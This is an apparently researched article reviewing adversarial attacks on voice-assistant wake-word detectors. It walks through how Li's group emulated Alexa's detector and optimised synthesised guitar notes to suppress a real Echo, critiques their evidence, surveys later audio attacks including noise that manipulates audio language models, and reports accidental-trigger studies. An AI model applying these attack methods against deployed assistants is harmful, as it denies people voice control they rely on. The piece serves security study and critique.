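Every request also has to pass the detector first, so a suppression attack disables the whole assistant. One reviewer called this a rather low-stakes attack because it can't expose private speech or carry out commands, but found it more technically interesting than a false-wake attack, since anyone can wake an Echo by playing a recording of the wake word.

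The group built a copy of the Echo's wake-word detector. They judged that working out the Echo's weak spots from its responses to many slightly different sounds would take too much computation.

### Building the copy

The emulated model follows the highway network that Guo and colleagues described in 2018. Four highway layers extract features from each frame's spectrum and pass them to a linear bottleneck layer. A context window then joins the results from neighbouring frames, and six more highway layers classify the sound.

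Where Amazon's highway block has a single gate, the students' version has one for the share of the input that it transforms and another for the share that it passes on:

output = T(x) · f(x) + C(x) · x

T and C each lie between 0 and 1 but needn't add up to 1. The emulation also used a simplified loss, the measure of error that training tries to minimise. The network learned to decide at each moment whether the wake word was present. The published paper keeps this training but also describes the model as recognising the six phones of "Alexa", without explaining how the two are consistent.

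The copy lacks the second stage that Wu and colleagues had added to the Alexa detector. This probably makes the copy harder to suppress than the Alexa detector, where a genuine wake word must pass both stages and the music could make it fail at either.

The copy's main weakness was its training data. The group first trained the network on three public speech collections, Fisher, Switchboard and TED-LIUM, which consist of telephone calls and recorded talks. They then adapted it to the wake word using recordings of four men and six women. Four of the ten were native English speakers. Each person said "Alexa" ten times, varying tone and pitch as much as possible. The group then changed the speed, tempo and volume of these 100 recordings to produce 2,000.

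The researchers used LJ Speech, recordings of one person reading aloud from books, for background and for speech without the wake word. They placed wake words and other speech at random points in ten-second clips and labelled the moments when "Alexa" could be heard.

The group put all altered versions of a recording in the same set, either training or test. They don't mention separating speakers this way, so the emulated model may have been trained on voices that are also in the test set. Altering 100 recordings varies their speed and loudness but doesn't provide the range of voices in Amazon's far larger training set.

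### How the group judged the match

The group compared the copy with a real Echo by playing or speaking "Alexa" to both:

| Detector and test | Precision | Recall | F1 | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy, from files | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.955 | 4,000 |
| Copy, over the air | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.934 | 100 |
| Real Echo, over the air | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.925 | 100 |

Over the air, the two F1 values differ by less than 0.01, which doesn't establish much with only 100 samples. If all 100 were utterances of "Alexa", the Echo accepted 92 of them, which is compatible with a true recall of about 85% to 96%.

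Two detectors can also have the same F1 but differ in strictness. A detector with a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.99 has an F1 of 0.93, as does one with a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.88, but the first wakes by mistake far more often. In the group's test, the precision values imply about four false alarms for the copy and seven for the Echo. These counts are too small to prove that the Echo was more lenient, and they can't be converted to false-alarm rates because the paper doesn't report how much other speech each detector heard.

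The group also drew a DET curve for the copy, covering miss rates from 0.06 to 0.14 and false-alarm rates from 0.010 to 0.018. Both axes carry percent signs, but the numbers must be fractions, because a miss rate of 0.06% would contradict the 6% in the table. The false-alarm rate is then 1% to 1.8% per decision. That would mean 3.6 to 6.5 false alarms an hour if the copy makes one decision per ten-second clip, and more if it makes decisions more often. The paper doesn't give the decision rate.

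Alexa appears on the same plot as a flat line marking its miss rate, because Amazon hasn't published its false-alarm rate. If the line is at the 8% that the group measured, the curve of any detector with an adjustable threshold will cross it, whether that detector is much better or much worse than Alexa. The plot therefore can't confirm that the emulated model matches Alexa.

The group concluded from this evidence that the copy's performance was of the same order of magnitude as Alexa's and that the emulation had "high fidelity". The conference's summary review of *Adversarial Music* also described the assistant as "well-emulated". The students had been more cautious, finding their curve visually comparable to the one from Guo and colleagues but noting that Amazon's relative figures made a direct comparison difficult.

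### From similar scores to similar gradients

The attack needs a copy whose errors respond to the same changes in the sound as the original's, so a similar error rate is not enough. The gradient measures how much a small increase in each audio sample would change the detector's loss. The group reasoned that the copy's gradients should resemble Alexa's because the two designs were similar.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out how much depends on this. Suppose an attacker changes a sound by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the copy's loss fastest. To a first approximation, the loss of the real detector then rises by

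ε · |g| · cos θ

Here |g| is the size of the real detector's gradient, and θ is the angle between the two gradients. The attack works as well as it would with the real model if the gradients point the same way (cos θ = 1), and does nothing if they are at right angles (cos θ = 0). A second of audio has 16,000 samples, so two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.008 in magnitude, and even a cosine of 0.1 would be far above chance.

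Two detectors can agree on every ordinary recording and still have gradients at right angles. For example, one might respond only to the vowels of "Alexa" and the other only to the "ks". Both would accept every clear "Alexa" and reject ordinary speech that has neither sound. Music that drowns out the "ks" would stop the second detector from recognizing the word but would not affect the first. Comparing their F1 values on clean speech would not reveal this difference.

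*Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment* (2023) measures how alike two models are in three ways: how often their predictions agree, how far apart their output probabilities are, and the cosine similarity between their input gradients. It treats the cosine similarity as crucial because the attack uses gradients directly. Li's group had only a rough form of the first measure. Scores from a rooted Echo could be used to check more closely whether small changes to a sound move both detectors' scores together.

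A good match at the start might not be enough either, because an attack usually takes many small steps. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023) describes how the gradients of the substitute and the target can grow further apart after the first few. Demontis and colleagues also found that simpler substitutes often work better. A complex model's loss has many small bumps, and an attacker can get stuck on one that the target doesn't share. A ten-layer network adapted to 100 recordings runs that risk. But the Alexa group pushed the loss as high as possible instead of stopping once the copy failed, and attacks that go past that point tend to transfer better.

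Results from speech recognisers are mixed. In *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues (2022) identified six factors that help explain why attacks aimed at a particular false transcript fail to transfer between recognisers, including vocabulary size and output length. Some of these obstacles should be smaller for a wake-word detector, because it doesn't produce a long transcript and the music only has to cause an error.

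Transfer can also be very strong. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) computed barely audible noise on public speech recognisers and tested it on private versions that started from the same weights. On average, the noise raised the private versions' word error rate from 16.4% to 92.6%, and the weakness persisted even after up to 1,000 hours of further training. Li's copy, by contrast, shared a published design with Alexa but none of its weights.

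*A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) suggests another explanation for transfer, that the robustness of the adversarial sound may matter more than the similarity of the models. It cites an attack that transferred from one recogniser to a commercial one after the attackers had trained the sound to withstand random noise. If so, music designed to work when played in a real room might also transfer from the emulated model to Alexa, even if the two models' gradients match only loosely.

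### From free noise to notes

The students started with the ordinary attack, in which every sample of the sound can change independently within an allowed frequency band. Fed to the copy as a file, this noise reduced its F1 from 0.98 to 0.32. The noise spread across the whole spectrum, and the students judged it impossible to play over the air. They also thought that a steady noise at a fixed frequency would make people suspicious and lead them to its source. According to the group's conference slides for *Adversarial Music*, ordinary household sounds, such as those of a fish tank and a clock, can cancel the effect of unstructured adversarial noise.

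The group therefore let the attack control a synthesiser instead of the samples. They used the Karplus-Strong algorithm, a simple simulation of a plucked string. The program fills a short buffer with D random numbers, which stand for the string's shape when someone plucks it. To produce each new sample, it looks back D samples, averages two neighbouring values and reduces the result slightly:

y[n] = γ · (y[n−D] + y[n−D+1]) / 2

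The buffer repeats every D samples, so the sound has a pitch. The averaging removes the high frequencies first, so the harsh initial burst soon softens into something like a guitar note. The decay factor γ makes the note fade. Apart from the averaging, the group's formula reduces a 440-hertz note to about 66% of its initial strength by the end, and the highest piano note to about 48%.

The delay D, in samples, equals the sampling rate divided by the frequency. At 16,000 samples a second, a 440-hertz note needs a delay of 36.4 samples. The nearest whole-number delays, 36 and 37, would give 444 and 432 hertz, so the program blends neighbouring samples to reach the pitches in between. Blending also makes the sound change smoothly with pitch, which lets the attacker compute a gradient with respect to pitch.

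The paper's formula for this blend can't be quite right as printed. It multiplies by the note's volume and divides by two each time the buffer repeats, even though the blending weights already add up to one. Unless the volume factor were close to two, a note would die away or grow uncontrollably within a few cycles. The code presumably applies the volume differently.

The group fixed each note's duration and let the attack change only its pitch and volume. They limited pitch to the range of a piano (27.5 to 4,186 hertz) and volume to between 0 and 100 decibels. In the over-the-air tests, they kept the music no louder than the spoken wake word, at about 70 decibels.

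If the tune had two notes a second, ten seconds of it would have 40 adjustable numbers, compared with 160,000 in ten seconds of free noise. The attacker would therefore lose most of the freedom to exploit fine details of the emulated model. But a tune is likely to withstand playback in a room better than a pattern of exact sample values, because each note lasts for many cycles and concentrates its energy at one pitch and its overtones. If the note arrives a few milliseconds late, or with an echo, most of that energy is still at the same frequencies.

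The students' music also worked better than free noise when tested as a file, reducing F1 to 0.11. This is surprising because free noise can in principle imitate any tune, so under equal limits it should do at least as well. But the students penalised the free noise for every departure from the original recording, and the music only where it would be audible over the voice. The result therefore doesn't show that music is more effective than noise of the same loudness.

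The notes were meant to pass as background music. One reviewer, who played progressive-metal guitar, thought they sounded more like surreal steel drums, found them quite loud, and doubted that many people would choose to listen to them. Another asked whether the plucked string mattered, or whether any synthesiser playing the same pitches and volumes would work. The method needs only a synthesiser through which the attacker can compute gradients.

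### The masking penalty

To make the music less noticeable, the group added a penalty based on psychoacoustic masking, in which a loud sound hides quieter sounds at nearby frequencies. MP3 compression uses this effect to discard detail that listeners wouldn't hear.

For each frame of speech, a standard procedure finds the strongest components, calculates how much each one masks nearby frequencies, and combines the results into a threshold η(k) for every frequency band k. Music below the threshold should be inaudible while the person is speaking. In the students' example, people in silence can hear some sounds between 3,000 and 4,000 hertz at −5 decibels, which is quieter than rustling leaves. Speech could hide added noise of more than 40 decibels in some bands.

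The penalty puts the music on the same scale as the voice and adds up the excess:

level(k) = 92 − (strongest speech component) + music(k)

penalty = average over k of max[ level(k) − η(k), 0 ]

If the strongest speech component in a file measures −20 decibels and the music in one band measures −50, the level in that band is 92 + 20 − 50 = 62. With a threshold of 55, the band adds 7 to the sum. With a threshold of 70, it adds nothing. (The students used 96 in place of 92.)

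The penalty can't hide music that plays continuously, because it compares the music with a voice, and most of the time nobody in the room is speaking. The students found that, in practice, the penalty concentrated the music in a few frequency bands, whereas music computed without it spread across the spectrum.

### Simulated rooms

The group also had to account for how a room would change the music before it reached the microphone. An impulse response r describes a room's effect on sound as the pattern of echoes that would follow a single sharp click. Convolution applies this pattern to a whole recording, written t(x) = x * r. If r has a value of 1 at the start and 0.4 after 160 samples, the microphone receives the sound plus a copy at 40% of its strength, ten milliseconds later.

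To calculate r, the group used the image source method, which treats each wall as a mirror and each echo as direct sound from a reflected copy of the source. They varied the room's size, the source's position and how long the echoes took to fade, and looked for music that worked well on average, an approach called expectation over transformation. Without the simulated rooms, the music stopped working when played over the air, which agrees with Protopopov's later result for speech recognisers.

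This part of the design has two weaknesses. The group simulated the same distances and angles it later used in its tests, with the music 4.7 to 7.7 feet from the Echo and the voice 4.2 to 10.2 feet away, so the tests couldn't show how well the music would work in arrangements that hadn't been simulated. The paper's formula also applies one impulse response to the voice and the music together, as if both came from the same spot. In the tests they came from different places, and the Echo has seven microphones that help it separate sounds by direction.

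### One tune for every utterance

The complete attack looks for the notes θ that maximise

E[ L(f(t(x + δ)), y) − α · penalty(x, δ) ]

Here δ is the music that the notes θ produce, x is a recording, and y is its correct label. The detector f processes the mixture after the simulated room t has altered it, and L is the loss. E stands for the average over recordings and rooms, and α sets the weight of the masking penalty. The group solved the problem by projected gradient ascent:

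1. The program synthesises music from the current notes and adds it to a set of recordings.
2. It applies simulated rooms and runs the copy on the results.
3. It computes the loss and traces it back through the detector, the room and the synthesiser, to find how each note's pitch and volume affect it.
4. It moves every pitch and volume a little in the direction that raises the total.
5. It returns any value outside its limits to the nearest allowed one, so a note at 4,300 hertz goes back to 4,186. This step is the projection.

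The program then repeated the cycle. The recordings contained "Alexa" at random points, so the music had to work no matter which part of it played over the word.

The loss also rises when the copy accepts speech that isn't the wake word, so the formula doesn't restrict the attack to suppression. One reviewer suspected that the group had first tried to cause both kinds of error, then settled on suppression.

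The same reviewer found a more basic problem in the submitted draft. Since the noise is the same for every example, the reviewer asked, "shouldn't the maximum be outside the expectation?" The students' report had a general formula of the kind the reviewer questioned:

E[ max over δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

This takes each recording, finds the best attack on it, and then averages the results. It describes an attacker who knows in advance exactly how the next person will say "Alexa" and can pick a tune to suit. Music playing in a living room has to be chosen before anyone speaks:

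max over δ of E[ L(f(x + δ), y) ]

Suppose that tune A suppresses 90% of one person's wake words and 10% of another's, that tune B does the reverse, and that tune C suppresses 60% of both. If the maximum is taken inside the average over people, the attacker uses A for the first person and B for the second and appears to succeed 90% of the time. If it is taken outside, one tune must serve both people, and the best choice is C, at 60%. The first value is never lower than the second, so putting the maximum inside can overstate the attack's success.

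The published paper puts the maximum outside the average, and its final formula averages over both recordings and rooms. The students' version averaged only over rooms, so read literally, it allowed a new tune for each recording. An intermediate formula in the published paper still limits the altered sound to a neighbourhood of one recording, which makes no sense for a tune that has to work on all of them.

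With the finished music, the copy's F1 fell from 0.955 to 0.117 on files and from 0.934 to 0.110 over the air. The real Echo's F1 also fell to 0.110. The music therefore transferred to the Echo, but this doesn't show that the two detectors had similar gradients, because any sound that drowned out the word would also defeat both.

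## How well the music silenced a real Amazon Echo

In a test with 100 samples, the music reduced the Echo's F1 score from 0.925 to 0.110. Li's group also ran 1,080 trials in a home, varying the loudness of the music and the positions of the laptop and the person speaking. *Adversarial Music* gives the number of responses for every arrangement, so readers can check the F1 result and see where the attack began to fail.

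### The trials in a home

A man and a woman said "Alexa" to the Echo at an average of 70 dBA (decibels adjusted for the ear's sensitivity to different frequencies). A 2018 MacBook Pro played the music at 40, 50, 60 or 70 dBA. The person speaking stood 4.2, 7.2 or 10.2 feet from the Echo, and the laptop was 4.7, 6.2 or 7.7 feet from it. The angle between them, measured at the Echo, was 0, 90 or 180 degrees.

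These settings give 108 arrangements. Each tester said the word five times in each, which makes ten trials per arrangement. Adding up the Echo's responses by loudness and by the laptop's distance gives these totals:

| Loudness of music | Laptop at 4.7 ft | Laptop at 6.2 ft | Laptop at 7.7 ft | All responses | Wake words missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 dBA | 0 of 90 | 6 of 90 | 14 of 90 | 20 of 270 | 93% |
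| 60 dBA | 0 of 90 | 10 of 90 | 17 of 90 | 27 of 270 | 90% |
| 50 dBA | 15 of 90 | 22 of 90 | 25 of 90 | 62 of 270 | 77% |
| 40 dBA | 33 of 90 | 35 of 90 | 39 of 90 | 107 of 270 | 60% |

With the music as loud as the voice, the Echo missed 93% of wake words, compared with about 8% without music. Turning the music down by ten decibels made little difference. With the music at 40 dBA, about a thirtieth of the amplitude of a 70-dBA voice, the Echo still missed 60%. Music that quiet can hardly drown out a word, so if the measurements are right, the detector must have some weakness that the notes trigger.

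The group found that the music didn't work below 40 dBA, but gave no figures. This sudden drop is odd, because the miss rate had fallen only from 77% to 60% over the previous ten decibels. Background noise could explain it, but the group measured just 20 dBA in the room, which would be very quiet for a home. Espressif, a chip maker, requires a test room below 35 dBA and recommends one below 30 in its guide to testing voice devices, *Test Method and Test Report*. The quietest measurements may therefore be unreliable.

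Li's group measured loudness with a sound meter but don't report where they held it. In open space, sound from a small source loses about six decibels each time the distance doubles. If the group measured the voice and the music at equal distances from their sources, music labelled 70 dBA would reach the Echo's microphones about 7 decibels louder than the voice when the tester was 10.2 feet from the Echo and the laptop was 4.7 feet away. With the tester at 4.2 feet and the laptop at 7.7, the music would arrive about 5 decibels quieter than the voice. Sound reflecting off the room's surfaces would shrink both differences.

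The results for louder music fit this explanation. At 60 and 70 dBA, the Echo responded to 26 of 180 wake words from the nearest position and 5 of 180 from the farthest. At 40 dBA, however, the tester's distance made no difference.

The direction of the music relative to the voice mattered less than one might expect for a device with seven microphones. Over all four loudness levels, the Echo responded 58 times in 360 when the voice and the music came from the same direction, 75 times when they were at right angles and 83 times when they came from opposite sides. Moving the music to the opposite side raised the response rate by only 7 percentage points.

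### Ordinary music at the same loudness

For comparison, the group tried three ordinary sounds: random tunes from the same plucked-string synthesiser, single notes from it, and ten popular guitar pieces from YouTube. They played all of them at 70 dBA from 7.7 feet:

| Sound | Responses | Wake words missed |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial music | 14 of 90 | 84% |
| Random tunes | 89 of 90 | 1% |
| Random single notes | 86 of 90 | 4% |
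| Real guitar music | 89 of 90 | 1% |

This comparison is the best evidence that the attack worked. The random tunes came from the same synthesiser at the same measured loudness, so neither the plucked-string sound nor the volume alone can explain the misses. From the same distance, the adversarial music also caused far more misses at 40 dBA than the ordinary sounds did at 70 dBA.

The group added the two synthesised controls because a reviewer asked how much of the effect came from playing any sound and how much from this particular tune. The submitted draft had compared the attack only with real guitar music. The group's reply, which NeurIPS published alongside the reviews, includes a table of first results. The caption describes the numbers as successful responses, but almost all of them are 0 out of 10, and the group writes below the table that the synthesised music did not fool Alexa.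 The caption is probably wrong. If the numbers count failures, they match the published results exactly.

The reviewer also suggested computing music that was as loud as possible but affected the detector as little as possible. The group didn't report such a test. It would have helped because two sounds with the same dBA reading can have energy at very different frequencies. The attack may have learned to put more energy at the frequencies of the most important sounds in "Alexa", which could disrupt detectors of many designs. Another possible test was to play the adversarial notes in a random order, which would have changed the tune but kept roughly the same mix of frequencies.

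The published controls show that optimising the notes against this copy of Alexa's detector helped, but not that the copy had to follow Amazon's papers. The group could also have tested this by computing a tune against a detector with a quite different design and playing it to the Echo. If that tune had worked equally well, the copy's resemblance to Alexa would have mattered little.

The control results are also inconsistent with the clean baseline. With ordinary sounds playing at 70 dBA, the Echo responded to 264 of 270 wake words, or 98%, but in the 100-sample test without any music, its recall was only 92%. Music shouldn't improve detection, and a difference this large would rarely arise by chance, so the two tests probably used different voices or conditions. One reviewer understood the experiments to use the 100 recordings from ten people, whereas the home trials used two live testers.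 If so, the 92% baseline doesn't apply to the home trials, where the Echo might have recognised nearly every word in silence.

### When the music starts

To test the effect of timing, the group again played the music at 70 dBA from 7.7 feet. The Echo never responded in 90 trials when the music started one second before the word, but it responded every time when the music started one second after the word.

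The second result is hardly surprising, since "Alexa" takes less than a second to say and was over before the music began. The group had told reviewers they would thoroughly compare different starting times, but the published paper reports none between one second early and one second late, so it remains unknown how much of the word the music has to cover. *Towards Reactive Acoustic Jamming for Personal Voice Assistants* (Cheng, Bagci and colleagues, 2018) found that ordinary jamming blocked the wake word every time if it covered at least 60% of the word.

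In a third condition the music looped, as it would in a practical attack, and the Echo responded 4 times in 90. It had responded 14 times in 90 in the main trials, at the same distance and loudness. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide only about one time in forty. The difference may be because the music didn't loop in the main trials; the group had told the reviewers that looping tended to work best. If looping isn't the reason, results from this set-up must vary between sessions by more than chance would explain with 90 trials.

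The group reported that the music failed without simulated rooms but gave no number of trials, loudness or distance, so readers can't tell whether the effect disappeared completely or only weakened.

### Too many false alarms for the text

The headline F1 score combines misses and false alarms, and the false-alarm figure is hard to believe. With the music playing, the Echo had a precision of 0.11 and a recall of 0.10. A precision of 0.11 means that 89 of every 100 wakes were false. If the test included 100 wake words and the Echo accepted ten, it must also have woken about 81 times when nobody had said "Alexa".

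Yet the group said false positives were "relatively uncommon". In their reply to the reviewers, they said they had tried to wake the Echo with the same kind of music and found this much harder than suppressing it. Eighty-one false wakes in a short test would have been more striking than the suppression; the old certification limit Berol describes is three in 24 hours.

An earlier result may help explain the low precision, at least for the copy. The students' course report on *Adversarial Music* gives the copy an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.997 on clean files and 0.15 under attack. If this is the ROC area, a randomly chosen moment of "Alexa" scored higher than a randomly chosen moment of background only 15% of the time under attack. Drowning out the word would lower that figure only to about 50%, but the music made background tend to score higher than the wake word. This reversal is a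 plausible result of maximising the loss, which rises with false alarms as well as misses, and it would make the copy's precision very low.

The Echo's reported precision is almost the same as the copy's. If false alarms were uncommon on the Echo, the group must have calculated this figure in some other way or made an error. Either way, the music suppressed detection. The Echo accepted only ten of 100 wake words, and even with just the seven or so false alarms implied by the test without music, its F1 would have been only 0.17. The recall and the trials in the home are more reliable measures of the attack than the reported F1.

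The group also didn't publish a DET curve under attack for either detector, or play the music for hours without any wake words to count how often the Echo woke. According to Pinzon, Amazon makes this kind of measurement when it certifies other companies' devices, testing for both misses and false alarms in silence, while the device is playing audio, and with background noise such as music from another device.

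The missing curve matters because a suppressed wake word could score just under the threshold or close to zero. Amazon could recover the suppressed words with a slightly more lenient setting if most of them scored just under the threshold, but no practical threshold would help if they scored near zero. Scores from a rooted Echo would have shown which was the case.

### Few voices and one home

In 28 of the 108 arrangements, the Echo didn't respond in any of the ten trials. If its true response rate in an arrangement were 26%, it would miss all ten about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). Zero responses in ten trials therefore doesn't establish that the attack always works in that arrangement.

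Combining arrangements gives more precise estimates. With the laptop at its nearest position and the music at 60 or 70 dBA, the Echo responded to none of 180 wake words, which puts the response rate below about 1.7%, again with 95% confidence. Across all trials at 70 dBA, it responded 20 times in 270, which is compatible with a true rate of roughly 5% to 11%.

These ranges account only for chance variation between independent trials. The same two people spoke all the wake words, so the trials weren't fully independent, and the ranges can't show how well the attack would work on other voices. The group doesn't mention whether the testers knew which sound was playing. Someone who expects a smart speaker to fail may speak differently. Using recorded wake words in every condition would have removed this risk.

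The group tested an Echo in one home and did not give its model or software version. They tried the loudspeakers of a MacBook, an Alienware laptop and a Logitech set, but reported only the MacBook results because those were the best. An attacker could also choose a good loudspeaker, but the high success rate applies only to the best of the three, and the group gave no figures for how much worse the other two were. They had also simulated the distances and angles they later tested, so the results describe favourable conditions rather than a typical living room.

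### The reviewers and the group's reply

The reviewers of *Adversarial Music* nevertheless found the demonstration convincing. One gave "It works. Plain and simple" as the first reason to accept the paper, and praised the video in which a meter measures the voice and the music. Another was surprised that such a simple attack could work so well, and thought that others might use the method for something more serious.

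Their main objections were that the music was too loud and unpleasant to disguise the attack well and that the stakes were low. The group accepted that the paper described a denial-of-service attack, which makes a system unavailable, but argued that the work was valuable because it showed such attacks are possible against a commercial product. The published paper suggests that the attack could be dangerous where people depend on voice control, such as in a car, but the group didn't test it in one.

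In the reply, the researchers blamed the harsh sound on the synthesiser, which has so few adjustable settings that the attack may have had to rely on volume and the sharp start of each note. They were trying other instruments and a neural synthesiser called NSynth, but the guitar sound had worked best so far. The published paper has no results from the alternatives.

The researchers also promised experiments on loudness, which they partly delivered. They published trials at four levels, but no simulation of how the detector's performance changes with the ratio of speech to music. They thought a universal attack on voice assistants would be "very difficult if not impossible" in the real world because it would also have to withstand other noise in the room.

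### Later suppression attacks

No independent group appears to have published a replication of the Echo test, although Li's group put code and demonstration videos online. It is also unknown whether the 2019 music would work on later Echo models. Later suppression experiments used a different target from Li's, a different sound or both.

The closest work, *AudiDoS* by Gong, Ramos and colleagues (2019), is from the same year. They computed a one-second noise that disrupts a keyword detector when a phone plays it in a loop. Their method raises the activity of the neurons in every layer instead of directly maximising the detector's error. A network normally recognises a word by which neurons respond to it, so if nearly all of them respond, later layers receive little information about the word. They shifted the noise by random amounts while computing it so that it would work at any moment.

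They attacked their own model, which sorted one-second clips into 35 common words and made 3.4% errors on clean files. On files, with the noise peaking 27 decibels below the speech, the error rate was 87% when the noise had the right alignment and 78% when it didn't. Random noise with the same peak level caused 31% errors. The group then played 100 speech clips through each of two devices in an office, 30 centimetres from the microphone, with the attacking phone beside the computer that ran the detector:

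| Device playing the speech | No attack | Random noise | Computed noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nexus 5X phone | 37% | 48% | 78% |
| SoundCore2 loudspeaker | 20% | 48% | 74% |

The experiment by Gong and colleagues supports the idea that a computed sound can suppress recognition much better than equally loud noise, even without careful timing. Playing the speech aloud caused up to 37% errors before any attack began, so a baseline in the same room is essential. But Gong and colleagues knew their detector's exact weights and tested no commercial device. Li's music, at 40 dBA, was also about 30 decibels quieter than the voice, and it made a closed product miss 60% of wake words from several feet away. The lack of a replication is more serious because Li's group did almost as well with far less knowledge and in a harder setting.

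Later attacks on wake words don't require a copy of the detector. In *Personal Voice Assistant wake word jamming*, Sagi, Sankar and Roedig (2024) report what they call the first detailed study of deliberately jamming wake-word detection. They varied the strength, timing and frequency of interfering signals, and found that a well-timed 2-millisecond sound could reliably block the assistant. Timing the sound this precisely requires equipment that reacts while someone is saying the wake word, whereas Li's music could play in the background.

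A sound computed to suppress wake words can also protect an assistant. *SUAD* (2025) describes a phone that continuously plays a small 18-kilohertz perturbation to corrupt wake words an attacker sends as inaudible ultrasound. The perturbation interferes only when it combines with the attacker's ultrasound.

The newest attacks aim at the speech models behind the wake word. In *DUAP*, Sun, Jin and colleagues (2026) computed one perturbation intended to make speech recognisers mistranscribe any utterance and speaker recognisers identify the voice as a chosen person's. They used an open recogniser, Whisper-small, for the speech part, then tested the result on commercial services. The perturbation made Tencent's and Alibaba's services get at least half of the characters wrong in 84% of test clips, and iFlytek's in 60%. The attack clearly transferred to closed systems, but Sun and colleagues tested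 it on audio files rather than sound played in a room, and they didn't test a wake-word detector. Their perturbation was also about 7 decibels louder than the speech, and unlike Li's group, they didn't compare it with ordinary noise at the same level.

In *Attacker’s Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues attacked language models that take audio directly, such as Qwen2-Audio. They computed background noise that made the models' answers much worse when it played while a user was talking to them. They could also make a model respond as if it had heard "Hey Qwen". That experiment doesn't test the small detector that an Echo runs before any audio leaves the device, because the large model itself reacts to the wake phrase.

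## Everyday sounds that wake smart speakers by accident

Smart speakers also wake by mistake when nobody is attacking them, and some do so several times a day when a television is on. A false-wake attack has to be compared with this background rate, just as the adversarial music had to be compared with ordinary guitar pieces. In 2019 and 2020, two research groups measured the rate by playing hundreds of hours of speech to commercial products.

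### Eleven speakers in a sound-proof chamber

Schönherr and colleagues placed 11 smart speakers from eight manufacturers about a metre from a loudspeaker in a sound-proof chamber. Four were Echo Dots, each set to a different wake word. The others were a Google Home Mini, an Apple HomePod, a Harman Kardon Invoke running Microsoft's Cortana, three Chinese speakers and a German one. They fixed a light sensor over each smart speaker's indicator lamp so a computer could log every wake and when it happened in the recording.

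The researchers used 13 sets of English audio, each 24 hours long. Five came from television series, four from American news programmes and four from speech-research collections, including audiobooks and recordings of dinner parties. They played every set twice, because the same audio didn't always wake the same speakers. They then replayed the ten seconds around each wake ten times to confirm it.

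Finally, two reviewers independently watched a video of each confirmed case. They discarded the case if anyone had said the wake word or a related word, such as "Alexander" or "computerized". Their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was at least 0.89, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The 13 sets add up to 312 hours of distinct audio:

| Wake word | Accidental triggers | One every | Wakes when someone said the word |
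|---|---|---|---|
| Cortana | 198 | 1.6 hours | 0 |
| Alexa | 100 | 3.1 hours | 6 |
| Computer | 80 | 3.9 hours | 43 |
| Amazon | 67 | 4.7 hours | 67 |
| Echo | 43 | 7.3 hours | 9 |
| OK/Hey Google | 23 | 14 hours | 0 |
| Hey Siri | 9 | 35 hours | 2 |

The Chinese and German speakers, which were listening for words in other languages, had between 0 and 15 triggers each.

The counts in the paper's text, such as 99 for Alexa, 57 for Amazon and 16 for Google, are slightly lower than those in its table. Each difference equals the count for the dinner parties, so the text apparently leaves that set out and covers 288 hours. The journal version, *Exploring accidental triggers of smart speakers* (2022), describes a smaller public dataset, with more than 350 verified triggers compared with more than 1,000 in the 2020 paper.

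### Reading the rates

Researchers often tune detectors to about 0.5 false alarms an hour, and every English wake word except "Cortana" had a lower rate than that. The four Echo Dots allow the cleanest comparison because they were the same product in the same room. Among them, "Alexa" had more than twice as many accidental triggers as "Echo", so the choice of word and the model trained for it strongly affect how often a speaker wakes by accident.

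The figure for "Hey Siri" is the least certain. If triggers occur independently, a count of nine is compatible with a true average of 4 to 17, or one trigger every 18 to 76 hours.

The table counts the places in the audio that woke a speaker, not how often a household's speaker would wake. A trigger that works half the time has a 75% chance of waking the speaker at least once in two playings, but only a 50% chance in a single playing. Counting over two playings can therefore overstate the hourly rate, by a factor of two at most. Discarding wakes that never recurred in the replays lowers the rate, because those were false alarms too.

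As the last column of the table shows, television news programmes woke the "Amazon" speaker 62 times by naming the company or the rainforest, where fires burned in 2019. The detector had recognised its word correctly, but nobody in the room was addressing the speaker, so the owner would regard these as false alarms. Counting them doubles the rate for "Amazon" to one unwanted wake every 2.3 hours.

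The dinner-party recordings are the closest to the conversation a smart speaker picks up at home, and the devices ranked differently on them. Google's speaker woke seven times in those 24 hours of audio, more than in all nine television and news sets combined. The "Alexa" speaker woke once, although it averaged about eight wakes in each of the other sets. One day of audio is little evidence, but a speaker that rarely wakes by accident during television may do so more often during dinner-party conversation.

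Most triggers sounded something like the wake word. "A lesson" triggered "Alexa", "commuter" triggered "Computer", and "a city" triggered "Hey Siri". Names were another common cause, perhaps because they are rare in training data. "Montana" triggered "Cortana", and "Eddard", a character in *Game of Thrones*, triggered "Echo". Only two triggers weren't speech, a ringing phone and a car horn. About six hours of environmental noise triggered no speakers.

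A wake word can also sound like common phrases in another language when a vendor uses it there. The German phrase *am Sonntag* ("on Sunday"), which appears in many weather forecasts, is easily mistaken for "Amazon". The Mandarin word *dàgē* ("big brother") often woke the "Echo" speaker.

### What the servers let through

For most wake words, cloud verification accepted about half of the sounds that had falsely triggered the speaker's own detector. Schönherr, Golla and colleagues judged this mainly by the speaker's light, counting a wake as accepted if the light stayed on for at least two seconds. Among the Alexa examples on their project website, "a letter" passed both the speaker's detector and the cloud check, while "we like some privacy" passed only the speaker's detector.

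Microsoft's servers accepted 8 of Cortana's 197 triggers, or one every 36 hours, which equals the HomePod's rate before any check in the cloud. The Invoke's own detector seems to have had a very lenient operating point, leaving the servers to reject its mistakes. This arrangement produces few unwanted answers, but it sends many short pieces of private conversation to the vendor.

### Building triggers from a dictionary

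Playing television can reveal only the triggers that happen to be in the script. Schönherr and colleagues therefore tried to predict them from a pronouncing dictionary, which lists the phones (speech sounds) of each word. They measured how far a word is from the wake word with a weighted Levenshtein distance, a count of the changes needed to turn one sequence into another:

distance = (s · S + d · D + i · I) / N

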